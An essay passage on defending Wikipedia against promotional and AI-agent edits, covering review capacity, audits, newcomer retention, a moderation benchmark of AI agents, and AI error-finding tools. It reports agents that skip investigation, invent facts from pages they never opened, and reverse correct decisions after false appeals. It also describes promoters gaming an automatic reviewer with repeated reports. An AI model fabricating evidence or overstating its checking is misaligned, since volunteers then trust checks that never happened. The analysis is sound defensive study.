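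Adding reviewers may not be enough, because an operator can also submit more drafts. If each reviewer clears ten drafts a day, the wiki that receives 1,100 a day needs ten more reviewers. At the invented price of 5 per attempt from the break-even calculation, an operator could submit another 1,000 drafts for 5,000 a day, and the wiki would then need another 100 reviewers. Lumino's audit also found that a few reviewers do much of the work, so losing a dozen of them to fatigue could do as much harm as a large rise in submissions.

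Slowing submissions requires less work from volunteers. Suppose 300 of the 1,100 daily submissions are resubmissions, and a compulsory wait between attempts halves that number. Submissions fall to 950 a day, and the queue starts to shrink. The wait delays an honest author by about a week. A limit on each account, like WikiVault's, would be easy to evade, so the wait should apply to the draft and its subject, whoever submits it.

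The third option is to check a few edits thoroughly and punish offenders more severely. This is a good way to catch text that is accurate but slanted, which a quick review tends to miss. Comparing one article with the literature might take three hours, so reviewers couldn't do it for 1,000 edits a day, but checking a random 2% would take 60 hours a day.

Random checks are far more effective when editors can link accounts. If a promotional edit is worth 1,000 and has a 2% chance of being caught, the operator profits on average unless getting caught costs at least 49,000, so the risk of losing an account worth 5 does not deter them. But if an agency makes 100 edits under one registered identifier, a random 2% sample has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them, and editors who find one can then reopen the other 99. If the same edits came from 100 unconnected accounts,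 the sample would catch two on average and the other 98 would survive.

Random audits of edits are still worth doing because they would measure what ordinary review misses. For example, nobody now has an estimate of what share of edits favour a company without good reason. If volunteers checked 1,000 randomly chosen edits and found eight that did, the true share would probably be between 0.3% and 1.6%.

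### What stricter review costs honest editors

Reversals and warnings drive away newcomers as well as vandals. In 2013, Aaron Halfaker, R. Stuart Geiger, Jonathan Morgan and John Riedl rated samples of new editors' early work by hand and tracked who stayed. Good-faith newcomers were less likely to continue if their edits were rejected, and rejection had become more common as Wikipedia strengthened its controls to cope with a rapid increase in edits. Automated tools contributed to the decline in newcomers who stayed. The study was observational and covered a period that ended well over a decade ago, so it cannot prove that the tools alone caused the decline or show how large the effect is today.

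For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models. Experienced editors knew how to adapt a model's output to Wikipedia's rules, and other editors mostly received their work well. New editors used models to make up for what they did not know but could not yet judge the output, so their edits were rejected more often. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but the explanation is plausible, and stricter review of machine-written text would affect these newcomers first.

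Requiring people to register can also reduce good contributions. In a 2021 study, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw compared activity before and after 136 wikis suddenly began to require accounts. Low-quality contributions fell, but most of the contributions lost were of higher quality. Because the change was abrupt and happened on many wikis, it is better evidence of cause than a comparison of open and closed sites would be. However, the study concerned human editors. An agent can register an account in seconds, so a similar rule today would probably still drive away casual volunteers while stopping fewer of the edits it was meant to stop.

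Holding edits for approval seems to do less harm than its critics expected. In 2022, Chau Tran, Kaylea Champion and colleagues studied 17 language editions that had adopted Flagged Revisions. The system was very effective at hiding poor edits from readers. There was some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of editing were moderate at most. The data predate AI agents, when the number of waiting edits depended on how many people chose to edit. If agents arrived at an edition whose reviewers are only just keeping up, the queue could grow quickly. Reviewers under this system also mainly look for obvious damage, so they would probably approve Palletra's sentence.

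Bad edits also stay up longer when automated review stops. ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts bad edits, stopped working for four periods in the first half of 2011, each lasting days or weeks, and Geiger and Halfaker used the gaps as a natural experiment in a 2013 paper. The typical time before somebody reverted a bad edit almost doubled while the bot was down, though people and other tools eventually removed most of the damage.

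### How well AI agents investigate an edit

AI agents could, in principle, review edits as cheaply as they make them. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as moderators on Wikipedia, Reddit and an online shop. They used 115 of the 750 tasks in their benchmark, MIRAGE, and 35 of those 115 were on Wikipedia.

In each Wikipedia task, the agent received a ticket about a suspicious edit and could browse an offline copy of the encyclopedia for up to 25 steps. It then had to approve the edit, flag it, revert it or escalate the case. The first page was usually misleading, and the agent had to visit three or four articles to find the decisive evidence. The articles were obscure so that a model could not rely on what it already knew.

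The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the scenarios are not evidence about the companies named in them. In one, a two-year-old account with 85% of its edits on pharmaceutical subjects "neutralises" an article on a drug company. It replaces a fine of 4 million euros with "a negotiated agreement" and deletes a mention of a European Commission review. The new sentence sounds encyclopedic, and a reviewer can see its fault only by comparing it with the original and noticing that articles on similar companies name the regulator and state the size of the fine. The correct decision is to flag the edit for discussion, because the account is too established for a reviewer to revert its edit without one.

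In another scenario, three accounts make edits within seven hours to the article on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where a disaster killed 167 people. All three add that later engineering research blames the industry in general more than the platform's operator. They cite no sources, and no such research exists. Two of the accounts are less than a month old, but the third is three years old. A reviewer therefore cannot rely on account age and has to notice that all three are making the same argument at about the same time.

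| Type of task | What the agent has to notice | Average decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim contradicted elsewhere | Another article gives different facts | 76.6% |
| False alarm | The flagged edit is acceptable | 73.6% |
| Sophisticated disinformation | A real source does not support the claim | 63.8% |
| Conflict of interest | An edit replaces specific criticism with vague wording | 45.6% |
| Coordinated editing | Several accounts push the same message | 10.2% |

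The average across all types was about 54%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 62.3%, followed by Qwen-3 235B at 61.7%. GPT-5.1 scored 54.9%, and Mistral Large came last with 41.1%. Choosing one of the four decisions at random would score at least 25%, so the models did much worse than chance on coordinated editing. They did best where they could check a fact against one other page, and worst on the two types closest to hidden promotion.

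These scores are also generous, because a defensible alternative to the best decision earned 80% of the credit. Such alternatives accounted for 27.4 of Qwen-3 235B's 61.7 points. Giving this credit is partly justified, because a model that passes a difficult case to a person does less harm than one that confidently approves it.

Most of the agents hardly investigated. They reached about 30% of the required pages, mostly because the starting article opened automatically. When Sakib and colleagues gave them hints about where to look, they visited slightly more of the right pages and reasoned slightly better, but their average decision score did not improve, and five of the eight models got worse. Agents also made up facts, such as details from a page they had never opened, in 12.6% of runs across all three sites. A volunteer who reads a confident report from such an agent may believe the checking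 has been done.

On Reddit and shopping tasks, the researchers also let the person affected by a decision appeal it. After a plausible but false appeal, the GPT model reversed 60% of its correct decisions and the Gemini model reversed 52%. When the original decision was wrong and the appeal offered good evidence, even the best model fully corrected it in only 11% of cases. An AI reviewer that reverses correct decisions this often would be badly suited to Wikipedia, where a promoter's agent can keep arguing on a talk page.

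These results warrant caution because each type of Wikipedia task had only seven examples, the researchers did not test human patrollers on the same tasks, and all eight models are older than the strongest ones now available. Today's models would very likely score higher.

The benchmark's answers can also be wrong. In one of the false alarms, an editor adds that the European Commission fined a paper company 88 million euros in 2008 over a cardboard cartel, and cites a case number. The benchmark labels this edit accurate and well sourced. But the case number belongs to the Commission's 2008 decision on a banana cartel, and its decision on the cardboard cartel dates from 1994. An agent that looked up the original decision would have had good reason to object, but would have lost points for doing so. The people who wrote and checked the task apparently accepted the citation because it looked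 right, the same mistake patrollers make with invented references.

### AI tools that look for errors

Models do better when they only have to point out possible errors to a person. Every day in October 2025, a longtime Wikipedia editor asked ChatGPT to find at least one error in that day's featured article. Featured articles are the 0.1% of articles with the community's highest rating. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) reports that ChatGPT found an error the editor considered valid in 28 of the 31 articles. One article had given the wrong number of floors for a New York skyscraper for over five years, apparently because of vandalism in 2020.

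ChatGPT was also wrong fairly often. Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, counts 56 suggested errors, of which Bayer confirmed 38, or about 68%. In one case, ChatGPT wrongly flagged a video game's sales figure as unsupported by its citation. The cited article was mainly about another game but did give the figure. An automatic editor acting on that report would have removed a correctly sourced fact. The prompt may have encouraged such mistakes, since it stated that there was at least one error.

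Bayer often had to study a subject at length before he could judge a suggestion. If a careful check takes 30 minutes (an invented figure), checking 56 suggestions takes 28 hours and yields 38 corrections, or about 44 minutes per correction. This is a reasonable use of an expert's time on an important article, but nobody could do it for every article on Wikipedia.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CLAIRE, a browser extension that shows readers possible contradictions between the page they are on and the rest of the encyclopedia. The Signpost reported the study's estimate of at least 80 million inconsistent facts. A tool like this could help with the drug company's edit if another article still mentioned the fine, but it would not help with Palletra, because a sentence that names one vendor and leaves out its rivals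 doesn't contradict other articles.

An agent could still do the tedious part of that comparison. It could collect 40 independent sources on warehouse software, count how often each vendor appears, list the other articles where Palletra was recently added, and quote the relevant passages. If it did this for 1,000 edits and passed 50 suspicious ones to volunteers, who spent 15 minutes on each, the volunteers would work 12.5 hours instead of 3,000. Even if half of the 50 were legitimate, the reviews would be well worth the volunteers' time. Volunteers would need to open the quoted sources themselves, because the agents in the benchmark invented evidence so often.

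### Who should make the final decision

Adding more copies of an AI reviewer hardly helps catch slanted edits, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If five people each miss a slanted edit 40% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only about 1% of the time. Five copies of one model may all miss it close to 40% of the time. People share blind spots too, but less completely, so a group of people partly avoids this problem. A promoter who knows which model a wiki uses can also test wordings on it beforehand, as with text detectors.

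Promoters could also exploit an automatic reviewer. A company that dislikes a true sentence about its data breach can report the sentence as an error and let the reviewer remove it. If the reviewer wrongly removes one in ten accurate sentences and decides each report independently, ten reports give the company a 65% chance of getting the sentence removed. The edit history would then show that the wiki's own tool made the change, which looks much more respectable than an edit by the company. To prevent this, repeated reports about the same passage should go to a person, along with the record of earlier reports.

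A language model writes the articles in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, and decides whether to accept readers' suggestions. Lawfare reported that Grokipedia appeared to have stopped on 24 April 2026, with no entry changed and no suggestion processed for more than three months. It had over six million articles by then. When ClueBot NG failed in 2011, volunteers could still revert vandalism themselves, though more slowly, whereas Grokipedia's readers could only submit corrections, which were no longer being processed.

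According to Bjork-James, the Wikimedia Foundation has chosen to use AI mainly to help moderators and patrollers, and to leave more time for human judgement and discussion. This is the better division of work on present evidence, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. Software can reasonably revert blatant vandalism by itself if it is nearly always right and anyone can undo its changes with a click. It can also decide the order in which volunteers read edits, or hold a suspicious edit for a limited time.

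A person should decide whether to remove sourced criticism, accuse someone of working for a client, or block an account over such an accusation. In these cases, the evidence is often ambiguous, a mistake can do lasting harm, and the people affected need someone who can explain the decision and change it. The reviewer should also see what the AI tool did not check. A message such as "No problem found in the two articles I opened" is more useful than a score of 97%, and reviewers are much less likely to mistake it for a proper investigation.
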